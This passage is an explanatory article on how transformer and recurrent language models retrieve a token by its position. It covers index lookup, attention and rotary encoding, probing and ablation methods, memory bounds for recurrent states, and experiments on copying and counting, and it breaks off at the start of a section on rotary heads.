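# How transformer and recurrent language models find a token by its position

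## The task and the parts of a model it involves

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token they have read and combine those vectors through attention, a weighted average over earlier tokens. Recurrent models are an older family that newer designs such as Mamba have revived. They keep a single vector of fixed size, the hidden state, and update it with each token. Both kinds of model can, with varying success, pick out a token by its position in the sequence, such as the third word or the second-to-last line. Researchers study how they do this mainly on small artificial tasks, because in ordinary text a model can often predict the right token from the meaning without using its position.

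### Index lookup and its variants

The plainest of these tasks is index lookup. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, define it as follows: a model receives tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_N$, possibly with repetitions, and then a number $p$ between 1 and $N$, and it must output $s_p$. Take the five tokens

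*fig apple plum pear lime*

followed by the number 3. The right output is *plum*. Had the number been 5, it would have been *lime*.

Because the number comes last, a model that reads from left to right processes all five tokens before anything marks *plum* as the one to keep.

Other versions of the task change where the counting starts and which way it runs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, arrange them by anchor (an end of the list, or another item in it), direction and offset $n$. With $L$ for the length of the list and $r$ for the place of the anchor item, the example gives:

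| Query | Token to return | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| third from the start | $s_n$ | plum |
| second from the end | $s_{L-n+1}$ | pear |
| two after *apple* | $s_{r+n}$ | pear |
| one before *apple* | $s_{r-n}$ | fig |

Each query also has an inverse, which takes an item and returns its position. Given *pear*, it returns 4 (from the start), 2 (from the end) or 2 (after *apple*). The inverse requires an item that occurs only once, whereas index lookup works just as well on lists with repeated items, such as *fig apple plum apple lime*.

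The four formulas make different demands on a model. A model can number tokens from the start as they arrive, but to number them from the end it must wait until the list stops and $L$ is known, then count back or subtract. Zhang and colleagues found that language models do much worse from the end than from the start. To count from *apple*, a model must first find *apple*. The count can also start from the token the model is currently reading. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) uses a number task in which a 2 at the end of the sequence means "go back two places". If there is another number in that place, the count starts again from there, and this repeats until it reaches a letter.

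In the five-token example, the third token from the start is also the third from the end, so a model that correctly answers *plum* could be counting from either end. With eight tokens, the two counts lead to different places, 3 and 6. An item's place in the list can also differ from its place among the tokens. If commas separate the fruit and each comma is a token, the third item is the fifth token.

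### Position and content

These queries all require position-based retrieval, which means finding an item by where it stands. Content-based retrieval means finding an item by matching what it is or what stands next to it. The popular needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide one fact in a very long text and then ask about it, measure content-based retrieval. Zhang and colleagues note that the best models now score almost perfectly on many such tests but still fail on short lists when the query is a position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) uses a matched pair of tasks to isolate the two kinds of retrieval. One is index lookup, counted from zero. In the other, the model sees pairs such as *fig#4 apple#1 plum#7* and then *apple#*, and must return *apple#1* wherever that pair stands.

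The distinction is older than the transformer. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network, which they called the controller, to an external memory matrix with one row per location. In content-based addressing, the controller produced a key vector, which was compared with every row by cosine similarity, and the best matches received the most weight. Location-based addressing took an existing set of weights over the rows and shifted it by some number of rows, regardless of what they contained. The two could also be used in sequence, with a match to find a block of data and a shift to reach an element inside it. Finding the token two after *apple* similarly involves a match to find *apple* and a shift of two positions.

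Graves and colleagues observed that content-based addressing is strictly more general than location-based addressing, since a row's content may include its own location. In their experiments, however, a built-in shift was essential for some kinds of generalisation. A successor, *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016), instead split each memory cell into a learned address vector and a content vector. Some transformers similarly give each token a position vector, but they add it to the token vector instead of keeping the two separate.

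### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector from a learned table. It then maintains one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, where it stays until another layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can write into separate subspaces (sets of directions) without interfering with one another. A single vector can therefore hold both a token's identity, such as *plum*, and its position, such as third.

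Layers come in two sorts. Feedforward layers process each token's vector on its own, so anything that passes from one token to another has to go through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token $i$, with stream vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the three matrices come from training. In the formulation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is

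$$a_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

with $d_k$ the dimension of the keys. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{a_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{a_{i,l}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j .$$

In the example, the number 3 is the sixth token, and the model uses its query for the lookup. Suppose *plum* scores 4 and every other token, including the number itself, scores 0. Then *plum* gets about 92% of the weight and each of the other five tokens gets about 1.7%, so the output is mostly *plum*'s value. A longer list requires a larger margin between the right token's score and the others. With 500 tokens in the list, a score of 4 would give the right token only about 10% of the weight.

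Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads, which $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine, is separable from what it copies, which $W_V$ and the output matrix determine. Index lookup requires a head to choose where to read by position and to copy the identity of the token there.

The sums above run only over $j \le i$ because of the causal mask. A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to it in advance, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. As a result, the stream vectors of *fig* to *lime* are identical at every layer whether the number that follows is 3 or 4, and only the number's own vector can differ.

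Attention heads can work by position or by content, and Urrutia, Salas and colleagues give a test to tell which. The test keeps the query fixed and swaps *plum*, in third place, with *lime*, in fifth. A head that had most of its weight on the third place before the swap is positional on this input if the weight stays there, now on *lime*, and symbolic if the weight moves with *plum* to the fifth place. They prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its weight evenly.

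### How a transformer tells positions apart

The score formula has no term for position. If $x_j$ depends only on the token, *plum* gets the same score wherever it appears, so a first-layer head cannot select the third token by its position. A positional encoding is anything a designer supplies to make the scores depend on position.

The most direct remedy is a learned absolute encoding: a second table with one trained vector per position, which the model adds to the token vector at the start,

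$$x_i = e(s_i) + p_i ,$$

where $e(s_i)$ stands for the token and $p_i$ for the place. Vaswani and colleagues tried this and also a fixed pattern of sines and cosines at different wavelengths, with nearly identical results. They kept the fixed pattern because it might extend to sequences longer than those in training. A learned table has no trained vectors beyond the last position that training covered.

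Rotary encoding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the token vectors. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed instead to rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position before taking the dot product. Llama 3 and Gemma both use it. The method splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions, and each pair has its own rotary frequency $\theta$, the angle it turns per position. One pair contributes

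$$\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\big(\phi_q - \phi_k + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

to the score, where $q$ and $k$ are the two-dimensional pieces of the query and key and $\phi_q$, $\phi_k$ their directions before rotation. The whole score is the sum over pairs. Positions $i$ and $j$ appear only through the distance $i - j$, so RoPE rotates by absolute position and yields a score that depends on relative position.

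*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard frequencies run from 1 radian per token down to roughly 1/10,000. In the fastest pair, suppose the query and key pieces both have length 1 and the query's direction lags the key's by 3 radians. For the number at place 6, *plum* is three tokens back and contributes $\cos 0 = 1$, while *apple* and *pear* contribute 0.54, and *fig* and *lime* −0.42. This pair alone is enough to favour the right place. But a cosine repeats, so in a longer list a token nine places back would contribute 0.96, almost a tie. At the slow end, the contributions of five neighbouring tokens with the same key differ by less than one part in a million, so a slow pair is useless for telling neighbours apart but well suited to matching content at any distance.

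RoPE depends on distance, and the distance to the third token from the start changes with the length of the list. That token is three tokens before the number in a list of five and six before it in a list of eight.

Some transformers have no positional encoding (NoPE), so their attention score is the plain dot product of query and key. They can still get some information about order from the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A head that spreads its weight evenly from position $i$ gives a marker at the start of the text a weight of $1/i$, and a later layer could in principle recover $i$ from that weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a transformer can recover absolute position in a similar way. Barbero and colleagues doubt that the proof means much in practice, because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees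 that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it.

### The hidden state of a recurrent model

A recurrent model needs no positional encoding, since it meets the tokens one at a time. At step $t$ it combines the current token vector $x_t$ with the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

After reading *lime*, the recurrent model has only $h_5$. That vector must hold all five tokens and their order if the model is to answer whichever number comes next, and *fig* has to survive five more updates before the output. In a transformer, *fig* is one attention step away. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the recurrent model needs more memory, because its hidden state must grow in proportion to $N$, while a one-layer transformer's width need grow only with the logarithm of $N$.

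The members of the family differ in $f$. In the simplest networks $f$ is a matrix multiplication and a squashing function, which tends to wash out old inputs. Gates are the classic cure. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, one for each dimension, that the network computes from its input and state and then multiplies into the update. Graves and colleagues explain the idea behind the long short-term memory (LSTM) network with an update of the form $h_t = h_{t-1} + g \cdot x_t$: the old contents carry over intact, and the gate $g$ decides whether the new input enters. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative, uses one gate $z_t$ to trade old against new,

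$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot c_t ,$$

with $c_t$ a candidate vector made from the current token and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplication dimension by dimension. If the gate stood at one half throughout and $c_t$ depended on the token alone, $h_5$ would hold *lime* at a strength of 1/2, *pear* at 1/4 and so on down to *fig* at 1/32. Under that rule the strength of a token depends on its place.

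State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, make the update linear in the state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t .$$

$A$ and $B$ are constants in early versions but depend on the current token in Mamba, where they serve some of the same functions as the gates in an LSTM. The choice of $f$ does not affect the memory argument, because Bhattamishra and colleagues allow $f$ to be any function.

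### Probes, ablations and interchange interventions

A model that answers *plum* might do so by any of several routes, and three kinds of experiment help to tell them apart.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. For the fruit-list example, a probe could be trained on the residual-stream vectors of every token at some layer, collected from thousands of shuffled lists, to output each token's position from 1 to 5. If it returns 3 for *plum* in a list outside its training data, position is readable from that vector. The lists must be shuffled because, if *plum* always stood third, the probe could succeed by recognising the fruit. For a recurrent model, the natural probe predicts the third token from $h_5$.

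A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a property at well above chance even when it was distributed randomly in the data and the model's task gave no reason to encode it. A powerful enough probe, given vectors that jointly determine the whole list and the number, could also learn index lookup itself and score perfectly on a model that cannot do the task. One safeguard, which Hewitt and Liang introduced and *Excess Separability* (2026) adapts, is to train the same probe on random labels and count only how far its score on the real labels exceeds its score on the random ones. A probe's failure is weak evidence too. If a linear probe cannot recover position from *plum*'s vector, that shows only that position is not linearly readable at that layer.

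Ablation tests whether a component matters. The researcher removes a head, a layer or a set of directions, or replaces its output with an average over many inputs, and runs the task again. Suppose one head puts most of its weight on the third token when the number is 3, and the model answers *fig* or *lime* as often as *plum* once that head's output is replaced with the average. Then the intact model needed that head. The wrong answers are still members of the list, so the model has kept the list's contents but can no longer select the right item. The result does not show what the head computes. It might do the selecting, or it might pass on a result from an earlier layer. Accuracy can also drop because the edit gave later layers a vector unlike any in training, which is more likely when the output is replaced with zeros than with an average. If accuracy does not change, a second head may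 have been doing the same job.

An interchange intervention tests a specific claim about what a vector contains. Researchers run the model on the example with the number 3, and separately on *kiwi mango date melon peach* with the number 5. They then repeat the first run, but partway through they replace the vector at the number token with its counterpart from the second run. If the output stays *plum*, the vector at that depth carries nothing that determines the answer. If it becomes *peach*, the model had already retrieved the answer and the swap carried it across. If it becomes *lime*, the swap carried only the instruction "fifth", which later layers applied to the original list. A probe could find the number 5 in the swapped vector in either of the last two cases, so finding it would not distinguish them.

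The same method works on part of a vector. If a recurrent model keeps the third token in its own set of directions, then replacing just those directions in $h_5$ with their values from the second list should change the answer to 3 to *date* and leave the answer to 4 as *pear*. Both answers matter, because replacing the entire hidden state would also produce *date*. A positive result supports the hypothesis on the inputs the researcher tried, but it doesn't rule out another hypothesis that predicts the same outputs. For example, the third token from the start of a five-token list is also the third from the end, so researchers need lists of other lengths to tell which of the two the directions store.

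## How much memory lookup by position requires

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can perform index lookup with a width that grows logarithmically with the list's length, while a recurrent model's hidden state must grow in proportion to that length. Both theorems concern what a model could compute with ideal weights. Training may not find those weights, so the researchers also trained both kinds of model on the task.

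### A transformer of logarithmic width

The transformer result comes from explicitly constructing a transformer that answers correctly on every list of up to $N$ tokens. Its width is $O(\log N)$, meaning at most a constant times $\log N$.

The simplest construction gives each position its own dimension, so position 3 of 5 becomes $(0,0,1,0,0)$. A query for position 3 then has a dot product of 1 with the third key and 0 with all the others. These one-hot vectors need $N$ dimensions for $N$ positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues use fewer dimensions by choosing position vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. At most $k$ vectors can be exactly orthogonal in $k$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with $k$.

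Random vectors will do. Suppose a coin toss sets each entry to $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$. Every vector $\mathcal{T}(i)$ then has a dot product of exactly 1 with itself. Two different vectors have a dot product of zero on average, and the chance of a large one shrinks quickly as $k$ grows:

$$P\big(|\mathcal{T}(i) \cdot \mathcal{T}(j)| \ge \gamma\big) \le 2\,e^{-k\gamma^2/4}.$$

There are fewer than $N^2$ pairs, so with $k = (8/\gamma^2) \ln 2N$ dimensions the probability that no pair reaches $\gamma$ is more than half, and a suitable set of vectors must exist. The construction uses $\gamma = 1/4$. By this formula, a list of 1,000 tokens needs 973 dimensions, almost as many as the one-hot scheme, but a list of a million needs only 1,857. The formula also gives more dimensions than are needed in practice. In the experiments described below, a width of 64 was enough for lists of 400 tokens.

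Each token's vector has three blocks. For the token in place $i$ they hold a binary code $\rho(s_i)$ for the token, then zeros, then the position vector. For the number $p$ at the end, the position vector sits in the middle block instead:

$$x_i = [\,\rho(s_i),\; 0,\; \mathcal{T}(i)\,], \qquad x_{\text{number}} = [\,0,\; \mathcal{T}(p),\; 0\,].$$

The query matrix reads the middle block and multiplies it by a constant $\eta$. The key matrix reads the last block, and the value matrix reads the first. So if the number 3 follows *fig apple plum pear lime*, its query is $\eta\,\mathcal{T}(3)$ and the keys of the fruit are $\mathcal{T}(1)$ to $\mathcal{T}(5)$. The number's own key is zero, so it scores 0 with itself. *Plum* scores at least $3\eta/4$ and every other fruit at most $\eta/4$, which gives *plum* an attention weight of at least

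$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}}.$$

This exceeds 3/4 once $\eta > 2 \ln 3N$. For 1,000 tokens, $\eta$ must be just over 16, so that the right token scores at least 12 and the wrong ones at most 4. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the length.

The head then outputs a weighted average of the codes, with at least three quarters of the weight on *plum*'s. Each entry of the average is therefore at least 3/4 where *plum*'s code has a 1 and at most 1/4 where it has a 0. A feedforward layer can recover the code exactly by rounding each entry to 0 or 1.

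The scheme works because the number 3 and the third position share a vector. A trained model has to learn this match, and a model with rotary encoding needs another solution because it has no position vectors to match. Storing $N$ position vectors would take space proportional to $N$, so Bhattamishra and colleagues keep the size small by using a known procedure that computes the $i$-th vector on demand with very little working memory.

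### A recurrent state of order N bits

The proof for recurrent models uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who both have a copy of the model. Alice has a list of $N$ zeros and ones. Bob has a number $p$ and must name the $p$-th digit. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob can't reply.

If the model solves index lookup, the players can use it to win. Alice runs it over her list and sends Bob the hidden state. Bob then feeds in $p$ and reads off the digit. If the state has $m$ numbers of $b$ bits each, the message is $mb$ bits long.

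No strategy can guarantee a win with fewer than $N$ bits. There are $2^N$ possible lists but fewer than $2^N$ possible messages of that length, so two different lists must share a message. Those lists differ in at least one position. If Bob is given that position, he has the same information in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Therefore $mb \ge N$, and the state needs at least $N/b$ numbers.

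That bound is for a vocabulary of two symbols, and the same argument gives a higher bound for a realistic vocabulary. With 32,768 ($2^{15}$) possible tokens, each token carries 15 bits, so a list of 1,000 tokens carries 15,000 bits. At 16 bits per number, the hidden state needs at least 938 numbers to store the list, and a list twice as long needs about twice as many.

Bob needs a message of order $N$ bits even if he only has to be right two times in three. Neither the number of parameters nor a positional encoding changes this bound. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that recurrent models whose memory grows more slowly than the input still fail at retrieval when they write out intermediate steps, or a chain of thought, before answering. The model computes those steps from its hidden state after it has read the list, so they cannot restore anything the state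 has lost.

The bound also covers linear attention, which drops the softmax so that a transformer can run as a recurrent model with a fixed-size state. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) applies the same kind of communication argument to log-linear attention, in which the number of states grows with the logarithm of the length. That growth is still too slow for index lookup, because the information in the list grows in proportion to its length.

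### What the transformer stores

A transformer of logarithmic width does not need less memory than a recurrent model. It stores a key and a value for each token it has read, for use by later queries. In a single layer of width 64, this takes 128 numbers per token, or 128,000 for a list of 1,000, against the 938 that a recurrent model needs at minimum. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's parameters, which stay the same for every input, from the memory it uses for the current input. A transformer's parameters barely have to grow with the list, but its memory for the input grows in proportion. Bhattamishra and colleagues defend the comparison on practical grounds, since researchers usually compare language models with equal parameter counts, such as a transformer and a state-space model with 7 billion parameters each.

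In return for the larger store, the transformer has nothing to discard before the number arrives. In terms of the game, attention lets Bob speak first. He sends the vector of his number, Alice scores her tokens against it, and she returns her part of the weighted sum along with the total of her exponentiated scores. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the players can compute the output of any one-layer transformer with $H$ heads by exchanging

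$$3m\,(b + \log N)\,H$$

bits, where $m$ is now the transformer's width. For the index lookup construction that figure grows only as $(\log N)^2$.

The same formula shows that a one-layer transformer must grow with $N$ to decide whether all the brackets match in a string of round and square brackets nested at most two deep. If Alice has the brackets in odd positions and Bob has those in even positions, they need to exchange at least $N-1$ bits to decide this. The transformer's width times its number of heads must therefore grow almost in proportion to $N$. On this task, however, a recurrent model can stay the same size, because it only needs to remember the brackets that are still open, and there are never more than two.

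Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model with a single transformer layer added at the end can compute whatever a transformer can, when both may write out intermediate steps. The added layer stores keys and values, so the model's memory grows with the input, as a transformer's does.

### Trained models on index lookup

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer of width 64 and five recurrent models on index lookup. The recurrent models, which had up to six layers and widths of up to 256, were an LSTM, two state-space models (DSS and Mamba), a linear-attention transformer and RetNet (a variant of linear attention). The maximum list length was 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 tokens, and the tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 64 symbols so that models could not infer the answer from patterns in the list. Each model trained for up to 250,000 steps, or about 16 million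 fresh examples, and was then tested on 5,000 lists of the maximum length.

The transformer reached near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand steps. The recurrent models got worse on lists longer than 100 and did not learn the task even with more than ten times as many steps. The transformer succeeded at several learning rates, while the recurrent models failed at all seven tried, between 0.00001 and 0.01.

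In a further test, two-layer Mamba models with widths from 32 to 1,024 improved steadily as they got wider. This trend is consistent with the theorem, although the gain was not proportional to width, and Mamba at width 1,024 was still much worse than the transformer at width 64. Widening the LSTM did not help. On lists of more than 100 tokens, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 1.6% for 64 symbols.

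The theorem does not explain these failures. A list of 400 tokens drawn from 64 symbols takes 2,400 bits to store, and a state of 256 numbers holds 4,096 bits even at 16 bits per number. Bhattamishra and colleagues also say that their bounds do not apply at the lengths they tested, and that the differences concern how fast a model learns more than whether it could ever learn the task. Even when a state has room for the whole list, training can fail to find an update rule that stores the tokens and a readout that retrieves the right one.

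### Copying the whole list

Copying has the same memory requirement for a recurrent model as index lookup. In copying, the model reads a string followed by a copy marker, then must repeat the string from the beginning. In index lookup, the model outputs only one token, but its state must still contain the entire list.

Jelassi and colleagues prove the copying bound by counting. Everything the recurrent model writes after the marker follows from its state at that point, so a model with $|S|$ possible states can produce at most $|S|$ different copies. For strings of $L$ tokens drawn evenly from $D$ symbols, its chance of an error is therefore

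$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

In the example with 15,000 bits, a state only ten bits too small could copy at most one string in 1,024 correctly.

Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string without looking anything up by absolute position. At each step it takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds the same $n$ tokens in the original string and outputs the token that came after them there. This fails only when the string contains the same run of $n$ tokens twice. For a random string of length $L$ drawn from $D$ possible tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is less than 1% for 300 letters and runs of five. The model's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

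They also checked whether trained transformers copy in this way, by putting repeated runs of tokens in the test strings. Accuracy began to fall only when the repeated runs reached five tokens. So the trained model was matching runs of about five tokens, which is content-based retrieval. A transformer's success at copying is therefore not evidence that it can find a token by its position. Recurrent models' failures at copying are more relevant to lookup by position, because both tasks require them to hold the whole string in memory.

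In the main experiments, Mamba and several transformers had about 160 million parameters each, and an LSTM had about 40 million, the largest that Jelassi and colleagues managed to train. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the LSTM did not learn to copy strings of that length. When training covered only strings of up to 50 letters, every model eventually copied those perfectly, but the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and those with rotary encoding did much worse than those with other position schemes. The best scheme, Hard-ALiBi, has some heads attend only to the last few tokens and others attend everywhere with no positional information. With it, copying remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

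Limited memory capacity cannot explain why Mamba collapses just past 50 letters. Fifty letters carry about 235 bits, and Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Jelassi and colleagues found the same gap between pretrained language models. Pythia, a family of transformers, and Mamba were trained on the same text, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting it. Yet the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied long passages of English far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Ordinary English is easier to store than random tokens because much of it is predictable, so they shuffled the words to remove that advantage. Compression had evidently helped with the ordinary English, because both kinds of model did worse on the shuffled text. Mamba's performance fell more, and the largest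 Mamba scored zero on shuffled passages of 300 tokens.

Researchers dispute how much of this gap comes from the architecture and how much from training. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did over 3,000 training runs on copying and on associative recall, in which the model sees pairs of tokens and must return the partner of a given one. On recall, Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates but almost perfect at certain values, some of which an earlier study's coarser search had skipped. Transformers did well across a wide range of learning rates. On copying, recurrent models again did well only within a narrow range. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how easily they train.

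The theorem holds at any learning rate, and Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that recurrent models recall better when they are wider. But their result on learning rates makes a failed training run weaker evidence of a limit in the architecture. In the index lookup experiments, neighbouring learning rates differed by factors of two to five, so the search could have missed a narrow range that works. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not test index lookup, so this remains possible. Other papers from the same year disagree about how well Mamba copies. *LaTIM* (2025), which presents a method for tracing how tokens influence one another inside Mamba, credits recent advances with a large improvement in its copying. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) still lists copying from the context among the model's weaknesses.

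### When the number comes first

The recurrent bound depends on the order of the input. Put the number before the list,

*3 fig apple plum pear lime*

and the model knows from the start which token it will need. It can set a counter $c$ to $p$, subtract one at each token, and store a token $r$ only when the counter reaches zero:

$$c_0 = p, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} - 1, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } c_t = 0,\\ r_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

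The counter falls to 2 after *fig* and 1 after *apple*. At *plum* it reaches 0, and the model stores that word. The later words, *pear* and *lime*, don't affect what is stored. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768, the counter takes 10 bits and the stored token takes 15, for a total of 25 bits, compared with 15,000 for the other order. In the game, Alice would now know both $p$ and the list, so she could send just the digit.

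Counting from the end takes more memory than counting from the start, even when the position number comes before the list. The list could end at any token, so a model has to keep the latest two tokens at all times to return the second from the end, and the latest $n$ to return the $n$-th.

Jelassi and colleagues tested how input order affects performance on a related task. The model received a list and a short run of tokens from it, and had to output the tokens that followed that run in the list. Training lists had at most 30 tokens. When the run came after the list, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer lists, while the transformers lost only a little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the run came before the list, the recurrent models handled longer lists perfectly. They beat transformers with ALiBi (which lowers attention scores as distance grows) or with no positional encoding, and only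 transformers with Hard-ALiBi kept up with them.

This supports the memory argument, since the two versions require the same answer and differ only in what the model must store as it reads. But the task is content-based, so the recurrent model compares each incoming token with the run in its state and doesn't need to track its position in the list. In index lookup with the number first, the model has to count tokens instead.

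### Which recurrent models learn to count

Recurrent models differ greatly in how well they count, particularly beyond the range they were trained on. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained models to output a running count at every token. Their "shifted start" task is the closest to index lookup with the number first. The input is a number, such as 45, followed by a row of identical tokens, and the model must continue the count with 46, 47, 48. Rows had up to 50 tokens in training and up to 100 in testing. The count never exceeded 100 in either, so the model had seen every number word it needed during training, but it had never counted so many tokens in a row.

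In modular counting, the count restarts after every ten tokens. In selective counting, the sequence mixes ten kinds of token, and the model must output how many of the current kind it has seen. Those counts never go above ten, but the test sequences are up to twice as long as the training ones.

The models were a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, the early state-space model S4, Mamba, and RWKV-v6, which builds on linear attention. The table shows the percent accuracy of each model with one, two and four layers on sequences longer than those in training. Each figure is the best of five runs.

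| Model | Shifted start | Modular | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 94.5 / 95.1 / 85.3 |
| LSTM | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| S4 | 96.3 / 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 100 / 100 | 59.3 / 66.7 / 72.9 |
| Mamba | 7.8 / 99.9 / 97.5 | 11.5 / 11.1 / 16.6 | 99.8 / 96.6 / 97.0 |
| RWKV-v6 | 29.4 / 30.8 / 93.8 | 8.2 / 11.0 / 12.8 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

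Only the LSTM was perfect throughout, with just one layer. Mamba and RWKV-v6 needed more layers to continue a count from a given start. With two layers or more, both reached 100% on modular counting within the training range, but outside it they scored close to the 10% that guessing would achieve. Their success also depended on the random seed. In an easier version, the model was trained to count one kind of token up to 100 and another up to 50, and then had to count the second kind up to 100. Mamba's best four-layer run scored 76.5% on this, but its median run scored 37.0%.

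Transformers did worse on shifted start than the older recurrent models. The best transformer, a four-layer model with rotary encoding, scored 98.9%, but it failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows.

A recurrent model that reads the number first needs little memory, and all five architectures can learn to count within a trained length. Past that length, the plain RNN, the LSTM and S4 are the safer choices. The LSTM was among the best models here but did not get above chance on longer lists when the number came last, so counting does not help a model that fails to retain the list.

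Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer models, Mamba and RWKV-v6, count badly because their state updates are linear. Linear updates speed up training by letting a model process a whole sequence in parallel, but they can change the state in fewer ways than the updates of a plain RNN or an LSTM, which apply a nonlinear function at every step. S4's updates are also linear, yet it was almost perfect at both shifted start and modular counting, so linearity cannot be the whole explanation.

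## How an attention head reads the position named in the query

Rotary encoding supplies no position vectors to match with the number in the query, so an attention head that uses it must find the position by rotation. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) worked out how a single head can do this. They also trained small models to see whether the models would learn the same solution, and looked for signs of it in pretrained language models.

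### Positional and symbolic heads

Fix the query, which comes from the last token, and write $L(x_k, j)$ for the attention score that token $x_k$ would get in place $j$. In the actual list, place $j$ holds token $x_j$, which scores $L(x_j, j)$. Now shuffle the earlier tokens by some permutation $\pi$. A head is positional on that list if every place keeps its score, whichever token lands there:

$$L(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = L(x_j, j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } \pi.$$

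It is symbolic if every token keeps its score, wherever it lands:

$$L(x_j, \pi(j)) = L(x_j, j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } \pi.$$

Swapping *plum* with *lime* is one such permutation, and the definitions cover all of them.

By these definitions, a head with no positional encoding is symbolic on every list, and a rotary head is positional on any list whose keys are all identical, such as the same fruit repeated. On that list, a head with no positional encoding is both symbolic and positional, and it gives every place the same score.

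A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every token the same score in every position, a result that Urrutia and colleagues call the exclusion principle. Suppose such a head gives *plum* a score of 4 in third place. If *lime* replaces *plum*, the score is still 4 because the head is positional. If *lime* then moves to fifth place, it keeps that score because the head is symbolic. Therefore *lime* in fifth place scores the same as *plum* in third, and the same reasoning applies to any other pair.

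Real heads meet the definitions only approximately, so the theorem gives a bound:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{scores}) \le P + S.$$

Here $P$ is the average squared change in a place's score when a shuffle puts another token there, and $S$ is the average squared change in a token's score when a shuffle moves it. If both are 0.01, the scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, and most attention weights are within about 15% of one another. A head that concentrates on one token must have a large $P$, a large $S$, or both, so the principle does not sort every head into one class or the other.

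A symbolic head, which gives each token the same score wherever the token moves, cannot perform index lookup in a one-layer model. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change the weighted sum of their values, so the model gives the same answer when *plum* and *lime* swap positions, even though the right answer has changed. This holds for any positional encoding.

The opposite result, that a positional head cannot match *apple#* to *apple#1*, also requires that the model output the token with the most attention. Urrutia and colleagues show why with a contrived counterexample that has two pairs and a query. The head's attention weights ignore content, but both pairs and the query can be recovered from its mixed output, so a feedforward layer can pick the matching pair. The labels therefore describe where a head attends, and later layers may still use content.

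### A rotary head for index lookup

The solution uses a single rotary frequency, so queries and keys have two dimensions. The list has $n$ tokens, and the number $p$ follows at position $n+1$.

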